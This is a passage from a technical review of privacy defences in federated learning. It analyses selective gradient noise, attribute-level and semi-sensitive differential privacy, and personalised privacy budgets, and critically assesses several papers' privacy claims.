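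Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) extended the method to the reconstruction of whole inputs in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*. Fully connected layers usually leaked most here too. Training for more epochs barely reduced the leakage, but combining gradients reduced it considerably. Noise and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, worked better in the more sensitive layers.

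### What uneven noise can gain

An elementary calculation gives the largest possible saving. Let $s_i$ be the furthest that the information to be hidden can shift parameter i, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on it. An attacker who knows everything else can distinguish two possible values of the hidden information more easily when

$$P = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

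is larger. With uniform noise and clipping to C, P is C²/σ² = 1/z², which is twice the zCDP parameter ρ of a single release. If $h_i$ is the curvature of the task's loss along parameter i, the expected rise in loss is half of $\sum_i h_i\sigma_i^2$.

The designer wants to minimise $\sum_i h_i\sigma_i^2$ while keeping P fixed. At the minimum, a little more noise on any parameter must buy the same privacy per unit of harm, so $s_i^2/\sigma_i^4$ is proportional to $h_i$. This gives

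$$\sigma_i^2 \propto \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{h_i}}$$

A parameter should receive more noise if it leaks more and less noise if the task is more sensitive to it. Substituting this into the cost, and comparing it with equal noise at the same P, gives

$$\text{uniform: } \frac{1}{P}\Big(\sum_i h_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i s_i^2\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{best: } \frac{1}{P}\Big(\sum_i s_i\sqrt{h_i}\Big)^2$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters. A hundred of them leak heavily and matter little to the task (s = 1, h = 0.01), while the other 900 leak little and matter a lot (s = 0.01, h = 1). With P = 1, uniform noise gives every parameter a variance of about 100, and the accuracy penalty is 901 × 100.09, or about 90,181. The best allocation gives the leaky parameters a variance of 190 and the others 0.19, which reduces the penalty to (10 + 9)² = 361, about 250 times less.

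Most of this gain comes from the mismatch between leakage and curvature. If all 1,000 parameters had the same curvature, uniform noise would add only 8.4 times as much loss as the best allocation. The gain disappears when $s_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{h_i}$. For example, if 100 parameters have s = 1 and h = 1, and the other 900 have s = 0.1 and h = 0.01, both formulas give 11,881. Uniform noise is already the best choice in this case, even though the leak is concentrated in a tenth of the parameters.

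The calculation also gives a reason to add some noise to every leaky parameter. As $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, $s_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ grows without limit, however small $s_i$ is. In the first example, adding noise to only the 100 leakiest parameters would let an attacker read the other 900 exactly.

A formal guarantee also requires a separate clipping bound for each group of parameters. If the client clips only the total length of its update, the entire shift caused by one person's data could fall within the low-noise group. In the first example, a shift of the same length confined to the 900 low-noise parameters would raise P from 1 to about 527.

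### Noise patterns computed from private data

The formula requires the designer to know $s_i$ and $h_i$ without looking at the client's data. If the client estimates them from that data, the pattern of the noise can reveal the information the noise is meant to hide. In the text models that McMahan and colleagues described, only the words a user has typed have non-zero gradients, so a client that added noise only to the largest entries would mark those words. To avoid this, the designer can derive the pattern from public data or the network's architecture, or can treat the pattern as a separate release and use part of the privacy budget for it.

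*Balancing Privacy and Accuracy Using Significant Gradient Protection in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) selects gradient entries by size. The client adds noise to each entry and to a threshold before comparing them, so that the comparison reveals less. It then adds Laplace noise to the entries above the threshold and sends the others unchanged. Across four datasets and three models, accuracy was on average 2.62% higher than with DP-FedAvg, a standard uniform method. Part of this gain may come from the method's new way of weighting clients.

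Zhang and colleagues state that this satisfies differential privacy. However, they assume that the outputs for two neighbouring datasets differ only in the entries that receive noise. In a real network, one person's data usually also changes the small entries, which receive no noise, so the server sees them exactly. They tested the method against outsiders who query the model to infer membership in the training data, and assumed that the server was trustworthy.

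A different design, NODE, adapts the direction of the noise to the client's data. Ren and Zhang (2026) describe it in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. NODE adds only noise that is perpendicular to the client's gradient, and scales it so that the angle between the original and defended gradients is always the same. When the cosine of that angle is 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the original gradient. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% with NODE, compared with 91.2% without a defence and 85.1% with the stronger of two settings of ordinary noise. The images that attackers reconstructed also resembled the originals less on average with NODE than with ordinary noise.

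Ren and Zhang are wrong to state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as ordinary Gaussian noise of a suitable strength. NODE's noise is perpendicular to the true gradient g, so the dot product of g and the noisy gradient g′ is exactly ‖g‖². If a client uploads the gradient of one photograph, an attacker who suspects which photograph it was can compute its gradient and check this equation, which a photograph with a different gradient would almost never satisfy.

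Keeping the noise perpendicular to the gradient also gains very little. In a network as large as ResNet-18, which was used in the experiments, random noise of the same length would typically change the component along the gradient by only 0.15%. The higher accuracy more likely comes from scaling the noise so that it shrinks as the gradients do.

### Hiding a transmitter's position

A radio map shows how strong a transmitter's signal is at each point in an area. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Radio Map Learning for Wireless Digital Twins*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict such maps from a plan of the buildings and the transmitter's position, and tried to hide that position from anyone who sees an update. This task suits selective noise because the position enters the network through its own input channel, so the architecture shows which parameters are most likely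 to leak it.

They divided the parameters into those directly connected to the transmitter channel in each of the network's two stages, and all the rest. In the adaptive version, a small neural network decides how to split a fixed amount of noise among these groups. It receives summary statistics of the client's update, such as the length and average size of each group, and outputs a share $w_g$ for each group. If d is the total number of parameters, $d_g$ the number in group g and $\sigma_0 = zC$ the uniform noise level, each parameter in the group receives noise with variance

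$$\sigma_g^2 = \frac{w_g\, d\, \sigma_0^2}{d_g}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the total variance is the same as with uniform noise. A group with 1% of the parameters and half of the total variance would have 50 times the uniform variance per parameter. The small network is trained against a simulated attacker that tries to locate the transmitter from the noisy updates. The network is rewarded for misleading the attacker and penalised for increasing the task's error.

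The experiment used 700 city maps and 14 clients, six of which took part in each of 50 rounds. All three noise methods used a noise multiplier of 3. Tian and colleagues report the error of the predicted maps in decibels, where a difference of x decibels is a factor of $10^{x/10}$. The table also gives the increases in error as percentages.

| Scheme | Error of radio map | Increase over no defence | Attacker's error |
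|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −16.16 dB | – | 24.86 m |
| Clipping only | −16.00 dB | 4% | 26.85 m |
| Single-step training (FedSGD) | −15.26 dB | 23% | 29.16 m |
| Uniform noise | −14.43 dB | 49% | 36.78 m |
| Directed noise, on transmitter parameters only | −15.66 dB | 12% | 42.26 m |
| Adaptive noise | −15.87 dB | 7% | 45.63 m |

Adaptive noise did better than uniform noise on both accuracy and privacy. The maps' error was 28% lower, and the attacker's guesses were almost 9 metres further from the transmitter. More than half of the 7% increase in the maps' error occurred with clipping alone.

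Tian and colleagues conclude that the location of the noise matters more than its amount because, they say, all three methods added the same total. Their formula gives equal totals for uniform and adaptive noise, but this is doubtful for directed noise. They describe directed noise as applied to only a subset of the parameters, with the same multiplier as the other methods, which would make its total smaller. The lower error of the maps would then come partly from less noise.

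If directed noise had the same strength per parameter as uniform noise, the attacker's larger error would also need explaining. An attacker could add the same noise to the clean parameters and get exactly the kind of update that uniform noise produces, so for a given model, directed noise can't protect better than uniform noise against the best possible attacker. The extra 5.5 metres of error must come from stronger noise than the description suggests, differences between the trained models, or an attacker that used the clean parameters poorly.

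The strength of the noise is puzzling too. For a network with a million parameters, uniform noise at this multiplier would have an averaged length of about 1,200C per round. Over 50 rounds, it would move the model more than a hundred times as far as the clipped updates could. Yet the error of the maps rose by only 49%, so the effective noise was probably weaker than the formulas imply.

The protection also increased only as training went on. In the first round, the attacker's error was about 25 metres under every scheme, so a server that kept the early updates could use those instead. Tian and colleagues don't give the error of an attacker who ignores the updates and always guesses the middle of the map, so it's unclear how much information still leaks at an error of 45.63 metres. The final test used the same type of attacker that the adaptive method had trained against, though this attacker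 learned from noisy updates, which makes it a harder test than an attacker unaware of the defence.

Tian and colleagues do not claim full differential privacy accounting for the adaptive method. The client clips only the total length of its update, so any formal guarantee would depend on the group with the least noise. The split into groups also depends on the client's own update, so it can reveal something about that update.

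### Defences that hide the whole input

Most methods in this family are designed to prevent an attacker from reconstructing a client's data, usually images, not to hide a single attribute. They differ considerably in which parameters they distort.

| Defence | What the client selects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | Features that are large but respond weakly to the input | Sets their gradient entries in one layer to zero |
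| TIP | The 10% of convolution channels most important to the classification | Adds noise to them |
| SelectiveShield | Parameters with the largest squared gradients | Encrypts or withholds them, and adds noise to the rest |
| Selective encryption with noise | Gradient entries that are most sensitive to the input | Encrypts them, and adds slight noise to the rest |

Attributes can leak even when reconstruction is prevented. A classifier can still infer a person's age or race from an unrecognisable face. In Cui and colleagues' tests, attackers could often still infer race from updates that Soteria had altered.

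### Soteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, trace reconstruction to the fully connected layers. Such a layer multiplies its input r, a list of features computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix W to give an output b. For one example, the gradient of the loss ℓ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}\, r^{\top}$$

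Every row of the gradient is a multiple of r, so the gradient reveals the features up to scale, just as a first layer's gradient can reveal the input. Batches mix the features of different images, but a phone often holds images from only a few classes, and different classes tend to affect different rows. When each client had two classes and trained for one epoch with batches of 32, the features that Sun and colleagues recovered had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true ones. With evenly distributed classes, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.48.

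The Soteria defence sets some of the features to zero when computing this layer's gradient. It selects those whose value $r_i$ is largest relative to their sensitivity to the image. Suppose two features both have the value 2, but the first changes by 0.5 per unit of change in the image and the second by 4. An attacker who takes a zero in the first feature literally has to move the reconstructed image by about 4 units to match it, compared with half a unit for the second, so Soteria zeroes the first. The prediction and the gradients of all other layers stay the same.

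The tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, divided among 100 clients. When the defences were strong enough to make the reconstructed images unrecognisable, Soteria caused no loss of accuracy, while noise and gradient compression reduced accuracy by up to 6% against one attack and 9% against another. At full accuracy, the error in the reconstructed images was up to 160 times as large with Soteria as with the other defences. In one CIFAR-10 example, Soteria made the image unrecognisable by removing 50 to 60% of the entries in one layer, whereas the image was still recognisable after gradient compression removed 80% of the whole update.

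Ren and Zhang later found that Soteria slightly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 91.2% to 89.2%. The word "provable" in the title of the original Soteria paper refers to a minimum distance between the true and the reconstructed image. The proof assumes that the attacker inverts the altered features as if they were genuine. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who ignores the zeros, and later attacks get around Soteria this way.

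### TIP and the channels that matter most

Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise to the parameters that matter most to the classification. They argue that these parameters contain most of the recognisable content and that noise elsewhere adds little privacy. Under the allocation formula, however, if two parameters leak equally, the one that matters more to the classification should get less noise. The calculation above also shows that uneven noise gains little or nothing if the task and the leak depend on the same parameters.

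After normal local training, the client picks one image from each class. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers, to measure how strongly each convolution channel affects the score of the correct class. It then selects the top 10% of channels in each layer and applies a Fourier transform to their kernels, the small grids of weights that scan the image. The transform separates smooth patterns (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). The client adds noise to the high frequencies and transforms the kernels back, on the theory that classification depends mainly on low frequencies and reconstruction on high ones.

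Most kernels in ResNet-18, the network used in the experiments, are 3 by 3, so the transform of each has only nine coefficients. With the radius of 0.5 that Wang and Su chose, their formula for high frequencies selects all nine, or eight if the program rounds the centre of the grid to a whole number. Either way, the noise is almost the same as ordinary noise on the selected channels, so the restriction to high frequencies can't explain the results.

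Wang and Su ran two reconstruction attacks on three sets of photographs and measured how similar the recovered images were to the originals. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, the stronger attack scored 0.57 on CIFAR-10 without a defence, 0.05 with uniform noise and 0.04 with TIP. By another measure, PSNR, the images recovered under TIP were slightly closer to the originals than those under uniform noise in all six comparisons. Each figure is an average over ten images. The two defences therefore offered roughly equal protection against these attacks. TIP was also more accurate than uniform noise, but the only evidence for this is one plot for CIFAR-10 with data distributed evenly among the clients.

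TIP adds no noise to the final fully connected layer, though Sun and colleagues identified fully connected layers as the ones that leak most. In their tests, the features recovered from these layers were enough to reconstruct an image about as well as the whole gradient did. Wang and Su didn't test an attacker who uses only the final layer.

They also give a privacy budget of ε = 5 per client and round, but this isn't a real guarantee. Nine tenths of the channels receive no noise, and the method divides the noise level by the number of perturbed layers, although each layer would need the full amount.

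### Encrypting the sensitive parameters

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up numbers without decrypting them. It preserves accuracy but is slow, so several methods encrypt only some of the parameters. Li, Yan and Liu (2025), in *SelectiveShield*, combine this with noise. Each client scores its parameters by their squared gradients, an estimate of what statisticians call Fisher information, and marks those above a threshold. The clients then compare their lists and divide the model into three zones:

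- If enough clients have marked a parameter, everyone encrypts it.
- If a client has marked a parameter but too few others have, that client keeps its value and doesn't send it.
- Clients add noise to the remaining parameters and send them unencrypted.

The noise therefore falls on the parameters with the lowest scores, where it should do the least harm to accuracy, and the most sensitive parameters have stronger protection. But clients openly exchange the lists, which come from private data and can reveal something about it.

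In a test with 20 clients and a stated ε of 1, SelectiveShield with the best of several settings reached 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.8% and 24.5% for uniform noise. Li, Yan and Liu tried 12 combinations of thresholds on CIFAR-10 with the same data split. Accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 58.7%, with a median of 54.3%, about the same as for uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, one setting gave 1.1%, while random guessing would give about 1%.

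The stated ε is also hard to believe. With uniform noise, a network of about 235,000 parameters reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST. But protecting whole clients at ε = 1 over ten rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and all 20 clients in every round, would require a noise vector several hundred times as long as the clipping bound, even if the noise were added centrally. A network could hardly learn to recognize digits with that much noise.

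Li, Yan and Liu switched off the noise and tested an attack that infers which classes occur in a client's data. The attack's accuracy was 1.0 without encryption, 0.9 when clients encrypted 2.3% of the parameters, and 0.4 when they encrypted 29%. Encrypting only a few of the highest-scoring parameters therefore prevented little of this leak. The test did not measure how well the noise protects the remaining parameters, and it did not cover attributes such as age and race.

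Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how well any attacker can reconstruct the input from the unencrypted part. Let m be the number of values in the input, D the number of parameters, q the encrypted share and σ the noise on the rest. The expected squared error of the reconstruction is at least

$$\frac{m}{\dfrac{D(1-q)\,S^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda}$$

Here S is the largest sensitivity of any unencrypted gradient entry to any input value, with S² averaged over the data. The constant λ represents what the attacker already knows about typical inputs. The first term in the denominator has the same form as P in the allocation problem, except that it uses the largest sensitivity for every exposed parameter.

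Encrypting 90% of the parameters at random makes this first term about ten times smaller, the same effect as increasing the noise by a factor of 3.2. Encrypting the most sensitive parameters helps more, because it also reduces S. But without noise, the bound is zero if any exposed entry responds to the input, no matter how many parameters the client encrypts. The formula then provides no guarantee, although a practical attack may still fail.

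Huang and colleagues recommend noise of only 10⁻⁶ per parameter, the level that barely affected training in their experiments. The formula squares the noise level σ, so noise this small gives a weak guarantee unless the exposed entries hardly respond to the input. For MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18, the two larger of their three networks, the bound stayed low until the clients had encrypted about 90% of the parameters. In practice, reconstruction became harder as the encrypted share rose, in line with the theory. Training can also tolerate more noise as the encrypted share rises, because fewer parameters receive it.

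Encryption protects clients only from parties without the key. In both methods, someone has to decrypt the sum before the next round, and the encrypted parameters contain no noise. Other clients and anyone who receives the final model therefore see exact totals for the parameters that the designers considered most sensitive. In SelectiveShield, a second server holds the key, and clients have to trust it not to share the key with the server that collects their updates.

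## Formal guarantees for chosen attributes and for clients with different wishes

The noise added by several selective defences does not support their stated ε. A designer who wants a real guarantee with less loss of accuracy can keep the inequality that defines differential privacy but apply it only to certain attributes, or with a separate ε for each client.

### Which datasets count as neighbours

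The guarantees for chosen attributes differ from the ordinary guarantee only in which datasets count as neighbours. Suppose each record contains a person's age, postcode and illness, plus a label for the model to predict, such as whether the person returned to hospital within a month.

| Guarantee | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, for records | One person's whole record | Nothing in the record |
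| Per-attribute | Any one attribute of one person | Combinations of attributes, which get weaker protection |
| Label | One person's label | Age, postcode and illness |
| Semi-sensitive | The sensitive part of one person's record, such as the illness | Everything else |

Label privacy is the special case of semi-sensitive privacy in which only the label is sensitive.

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied per-attribute differential privacy in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* because many deployments use an ε of 10 or more. At ε = 10, an attacker who knows everything else can, in the worst case, infer a yes-or-no fact with 99.995% accuracy. If a record has 20 attributes, each with its own guarantee of ε₀ = 0.5, the bound for the whole record is still 20 × 0.5 = 10. But an attacker guessing one yes-or-no attribute, with both values equally likely, is right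 at most 62% of the time. For three attributes together, the bound is 1.5, and the attacker can tell two versions of them apart at most 82% of the time.

The 62% figure applies only if the attribute can change without changing others. An illness usually changes a person's medication and number of appointments. If the record lists all three, hiding the illness means hiding three attributes, so the relevant figure is 82%.

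Per-attribute privacy can achieve the same accuracy with far less data. To estimate how often each combination of d yes-or-no attributes occurs, the standard method requires data from a number of people proportional to d, while the method of Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues requires a number proportional to log d.

The narrower definitions suit federated learning poorly. They require the sensitive attribute to be a separate field in the record, but a speaker's accent is not a separate field in a voice recording. Semi-sensitive privacy also treats the rest of the record as public, so an algorithm that published everyone's age and postcode would satisfy it, even though clients join federated training to keep such data on their devices.

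### Convex learning with sensitive features

*On Convex Optimization with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how much accuracy is lost under semi-sensitive privacy when the loss function is convex. Let k be the number of values the sensitive part can take. One yes-or-no attribute gives k = 2, and 20 give k = 2²⁰, about a million. The bounds below are multiples of LR, the maximum slope times the radius of the search region, and omit factors logarithmic in the number of people n.

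An algorithm from 2021 had an expected excess loss of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}$$

while the best known lower bound was of order 1/(ε√n), with no dependence on k. The new algorithm achieves

$$\frac{\left(\log(1/\delta)\,\log k\right)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n}}$$

Going from one yes-or-no attribute to 20 multiplies the old bound by about 700 and the new one by about 2. Some growth is unavoidable, because Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(log k/(εn)) for δ well below 1/k. The older lower bound can hold only for ε near 1 or above, because at much smaller ε it would exceed what the new algorithm achieves.

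The algorithm guesses the sensitive values and corrects its guesses only when they lead training astray:

1. For each person, it starts with the belief that all k sensitive values are equally likely.
2. At each training step, it computes the gradient that these beliefs predict, using the non-sensitive features exactly.
3. It runs a noisy test of whether the prediction is close to the true gradient. If so, training uses the prediction.
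4. If not, it adds Gaussian noise to the true gradient and makes the sensitive values that would explain the difference more likely. It then repeats the test.

One correction might move a belief about a yes-or-no attribute from 50:50 to 55:45. Only corrections use up the privacy budget, and there can't be many of them. Averaged over everyone, the negative logarithm of the probability that the beliefs assign to a person's true value starts at ln k, falls by at least η² with each correction, and can't go below zero. So there are fewer than ln k/η² corrections, where η depends on the accuracy required.

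The number of parameters d doesn't appear in the bound, even though step 4 adds noise to all d of them. The correction uses the noisy gradient only through its dot product with the gradient that each possible value would produce. In a large model, nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to those gradients and so has no effect.

Ordinary differential privacy has an excess loss of order √d/(εn). Ignoring logarithms, the semi-sensitive bound is smaller when d is greater than εn. With a million parameters, 10,000 people and ε = 1, the semi-sensitive bound is 0.01 and the ordinary bound is 0.1. With 100 million people, they are 0.0001 and 0.00001, so an ordinary private algorithm is the better choice, and it protects the sensitive attributes as well.

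These figures show how the bounds scale, not what a real system would achieve. For a yes-or-no attribute with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the constants in the proof make the guarantee informative only above roughly 100 billion records. A sharper analysis could probably lower this threshold a great deal. The algorithm also needs one party to hold every record, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

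### Neural networks with public features

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to neural networks. The designer chooses a function Ψ that extracts the public part of a record. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one record, x in one and x′ in the other, and both records have the same public part, Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). The sensitive part doesn't have to be a column in a table. For a photograph of a car, Ψ could return the image with the number plate masked.

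They adapted DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips each example's gradient. Simply treating some features as public loses the extra privacy that comes from using a random sample of the data at each step. They recovered this privacy by drawing two separate batches per step.

They trained an image generator on animal faces at ε = 8, with a blurred version of each photograph as the public part. Its FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 101.9, compared with 286.7 under ordinary differential privacy at the same ε. The same ε doesn't give the same protection in both cases, however, because the new guarantee lets the model reveal anything visible in the blurred photographs.

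Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't limit membership inference, and that the public part may identify someone, as when a car is so unusual that people know its owner. If software selects what to mask, its mistakes also expose private data. The method trains on data held in one place, so a federated version would also have to protect the "public" features from the server, for example with secure aggregation.

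### Properties of a whole dataset

Differential privacy for records doesn't hide statistics of a whole dataset, just as it doesn't hide an attribute that all of a client's records share. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes the share who have a certain disease, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, so the published share is typically accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The noise protects each patient without hiding the hospital's disease rate. Rates of 10% and 20% differ by 1,000 records, and for a change of that size the guarantee weakens to ε = 1,000.

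Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, defined a guarantee for this case using Pufferfish, a general framework for privacy definitions. The designer specifies a set of secrets, such as "the rate is 10%" and "the rate is 20%", the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of distributions that might have produced the data. For every θ in Θ, every such pair $(s_i, s_j)$ and every set of outputs T, the mechanism M must satisfy

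$$\Pr[M(X)\in T \mid s_i,\theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in T \mid s_j,\theta]+\delta$$

This guarantee compares typical datasets in which one secret is true with typical datasets in which the other secret is true, instead of two datasets that differ in one record. A related version protects the distribution the data came from, such as the demographic mix of a company's target market.

The noise required depends on how strongly the secret affects the output. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees publishes its average salary and wants to hide whether 30% or 70% of them are women. If men earn 5,000 more on average, the average salary differs by 2,000 between the two cases, and the noise must hide that difference. With salaries capped at 200,000, one person can change the average by only 20, so ordinary differential privacy would need about a hundredth of the noise. If men and women had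 the same distribution of salaries, the firm would need no noise to hide the share of women.

With attribute privacy, a client in federated learning would add noise only to the extent that its update depends on the sensitive attribute. Differential privacy for whole clients hides the attribute too, but with only five hospitals, the noise it requires would make the model too inaccurate. Attribute privacy requires a realistic set Θ of possible data distributions, and the guarantee may fail if the true distribution isn't in it. One of the efficient mechanisms that Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings propose works for normally distributed attributes and for outputs such as averages, and they extend it to approximately normal data, but a neural network's update is a much more complicated function of the data. Federated training can also involve hundreds of rounds, and Pufferfish guarantees for single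 releases don't automatically combine into a guarantee for repeated releases. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Weighting clients by their noise

Another way to reduce the accuracy lost to noise is to give clients different values of ε. Suppose two clients send noisy versions of the same number. Client A accepts weak protection and adds noise with variance 1, while client B wants strong protection and adds noise with variance 9. A plain average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using A alone. Weights inversely proportional to the variances, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, reduce the variance to 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9, slightly better than A alone.

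The weights also change how much each client's data counts. If A's true value is 0 and B's is 1, the fair average is 0.5, but the weighted average is centred on 0.1. Weighting reduces noise but biases the average towards clients who ask for less privacy.

Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, compared such weighting with a simpler rule in which a trusted server chooses a single ε, drops everyone who wants stronger protection and treats the rest equally. For estimating an average with two levels of ε, the simple rule's squared error is at most four times that of the best weighting, or at most twice if one group's data is public. The gap can grow with many levels, but only in unusual combinations of group sizes and budgets. If one person wants ε = 0.01 and everyone else accepts ε = 1, nearly all the gain comes from leaving that person out.

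### Gains from opt-outs and personal budgets

In *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami (2021) tested weighting on neural networks. Clients had privacy by default (ε = 0.6, δ = 10⁻⁴), and a random 5% opted out. The table shows the shared model's percentage accuracy on FMNIST, an image dataset divided among 3,383 clients.

| Scheme | Server's test data | Private clients' data | Opted-out clients' data |
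|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy for everyone | 77.61 | 77.62 | – |
| Opt-out, equal weights | 75.87 | 75.77 | 74.41 |
| Opt-out, private clients weighted at 1% | 86.88 | 85.36 | 90.02 |
| No privacy for anyone | 89.65 | – | 89.35 |

Opting out didn't help when all clients had equal weights. The server adds noise once to the private clients' average, and a few clients opting out doesn't change how much of that noise ends up in the shared model. With the weighting, the 5% who opted out received 84% of the total weight, which reduced the noise in the shared model to about a sixth of its previous level. Private clients gained almost eight percentage points in accuracy as well.

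The gain was much smaller on FEMNIST, a similar dataset, where the best weighting improved accuracy on the server's test data from 75.4% to 76.5%. With that weighting, the model was 84% accurate for clients who had opted out and 78% for those who hadn't. Clients who opt out may also differ systematically from the rest. In a test where the clients who opted out all held images of the digit 7, a moderate weighting gave them 97% accuracy and the others 90%. Aldaghri and colleagues assumed that choosing the weights by trial and error reveals nothing about the clients, and they acknowledge that they didn't check this.

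In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) gave every training example its own privacy budget ε in centralised training. One of their methods draws examples with a larger ε more often, and the other clips their gradients less. If the noise has standard deviation 2, an example whose gradient is clipped to length 1 has an effective noise multiplier of 2, while one clipped to length 2 has a multiplier of 1. The second example is therefore less protected and influences the model more.

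On CIFAR-10, the clipping method reached 58.0% accuracy with budgets of ε = 1, 2 and 3 for 34%, 43% and 23% of the examples, compared with 52.8% when every example had ε = 1. With budgets from 5 to 10, the improvement was only 1.3 percentage points for a ResNet-18 and 0.6 for fine-tuning the language model BERT. These comparisons use the strictest budget as the baseline, which Cyffers and Ziani consider too easy to beat.

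Recent methods combine these ideas to bring personal privacy budgets to federated neural networks, though they have been tested mostly on small image benchmarks. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) groups clients by budget, applies the strictest budget within each group and optimises how often the server samples from each group. *PAC-DP* (2026) learns which clipping bound suits each ε. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* takes budgets into account when selecting clients, and reports up to 10% higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than existing selection methods.

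### How other people's choices affect protection

Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that a personal budget does not give people full control over their own risk when the method varies how often it draws each example. Such methods keep the average batch size fixed. If many people choose strict budgets, the algorithm draws their data less often and has to draw everyone else's more often. It then adjusts the noise so that everyone still has the promised (ε, δ) guarantee.

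But a single pair (ε, δ) doesn't fully describe the protection. Each algorithm satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and two algorithms that share one pair can differ in the others. Other people's choices can therefore increase someone's risk without violating the guarantee. Kaiser and colleagues showed that participants who collude, or whoever assigns the budgets, can exploit this. Their attacks made membership inference easier against 62% of the people they targeted. They propose adding a third number to the guarantee to limit this excess risk.

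### What a choice of protection reveals

Choosing a strict privacy setting can itself reveal information about a client. Suppose 10% of clients have an illness, and 60% of them choose the strict setting, compared with 20% of healthy clients. Of every 100 clients, 6 who are ill and 18 who are healthy then choose it. Anyone who sees that a client chose it can therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the client is ill from 10% to 25%, without examining an update.

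Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, point out that the standard definition of personalised privacy doesn't cover this leak. It compares datasets in which one person's data changes but their budget stays the same. A system that published everyone's budget would satisfy the definition, because the published budgets wouldn't differ between those datasets.

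The problem is more direct when software derives the budget from the data. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García, 2026) sets each client's budget according to the risk of re-identifying people in its records. On tabular data, this gave lower model error than a fixed budget, but anyone who learns the budget also learns something about that risk.

Protecting people's choice of privacy budget as strictly as their data would remove the benefit of letting them choose. Cyffers and Ziani prove a result long known among specialists, that if neighbouring datasets may differ in a person's budget as well as their data, everyone effectively gets the strictest budget, up to a factor of two in ε. Chaudhuri and Courtade avoid this by comparing a dataset that includes a person with one that omits both their data and their budget. Someone who asks for strict protection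 then looks almost the same as someone who never took part. This helps less against an attacker who already knows that the person took part, and who can then infer the strict budget by ruling out the weaker ones.

Their definition also assumes a trusted server that knows everyone's data and budget. Boenisch and colleagues likewise argue that budgets should stay confidential, but that the party training the model may know them because it already has the data. In federated learning the server doesn't have the data, so a client's choice of budget gives it new information. If clients add their own noise and keep their budgets secret, the server can't tell which updates are reliable enough to deserve more weight. Secure aggregation could help. Each client would multiply its update by its weight before masking it, and the server would learn only the weighted sum and the total weight. The server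 would then have to trust clients not to exaggerate their weights.

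## Does selective protection survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Suppose an attacker reduces each client's update to a single score to guess whether the client is a woman or a man. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is +1 for women and −1 for men. An attacker who answers "woman" whenever the score is positive is right 84% of the time. A defence then moves every score by 3 towards the wrong answer, so the mean becomes −2 for women and +2 for men. A static attacker, who keeps the old rule, is right only 2% of the time. An adaptive attacker reverses the rule and is right 98% of the time, more often than without any defence.

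The defence uses the client's true gender to decide which way to move the score, so the shift itself reveals gender. The two means were 2 apart before the shift and are 4 apart after it. A shift of 1 would have put both means at zero and hidden gender completely. But a defender who tests the defence only against the static attacker has no reason to stop at 1, because that attacker's success keeps falling as the shift grows. If the defender instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3, drawn without regard to gender, the old rule is right 62% of the time and no other rule does better.

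Spreading the shift over many parameters makes it small on each one but doesn't hide it from an attacker who knows the pattern. Suppose the defence changes each of 10,000 parameters by 0.05, using one pattern of pluses and minuses for women and the opposite pattern for men, and that each parameter varies independently between clients with standard deviation 1. The attacker can flip the sign of every parameter that has a minus in the women's pattern, then add up all the parameters. The defence contributes +500 to this total for women and −500 for men, while natural variation in the total has a standard deviation of 100, so the attacker would almost never be wrong. Real parameters are correlated and the pattern differs somewhat between clients, so the separation would usually be smaller.

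### Attribute inference on five datasets

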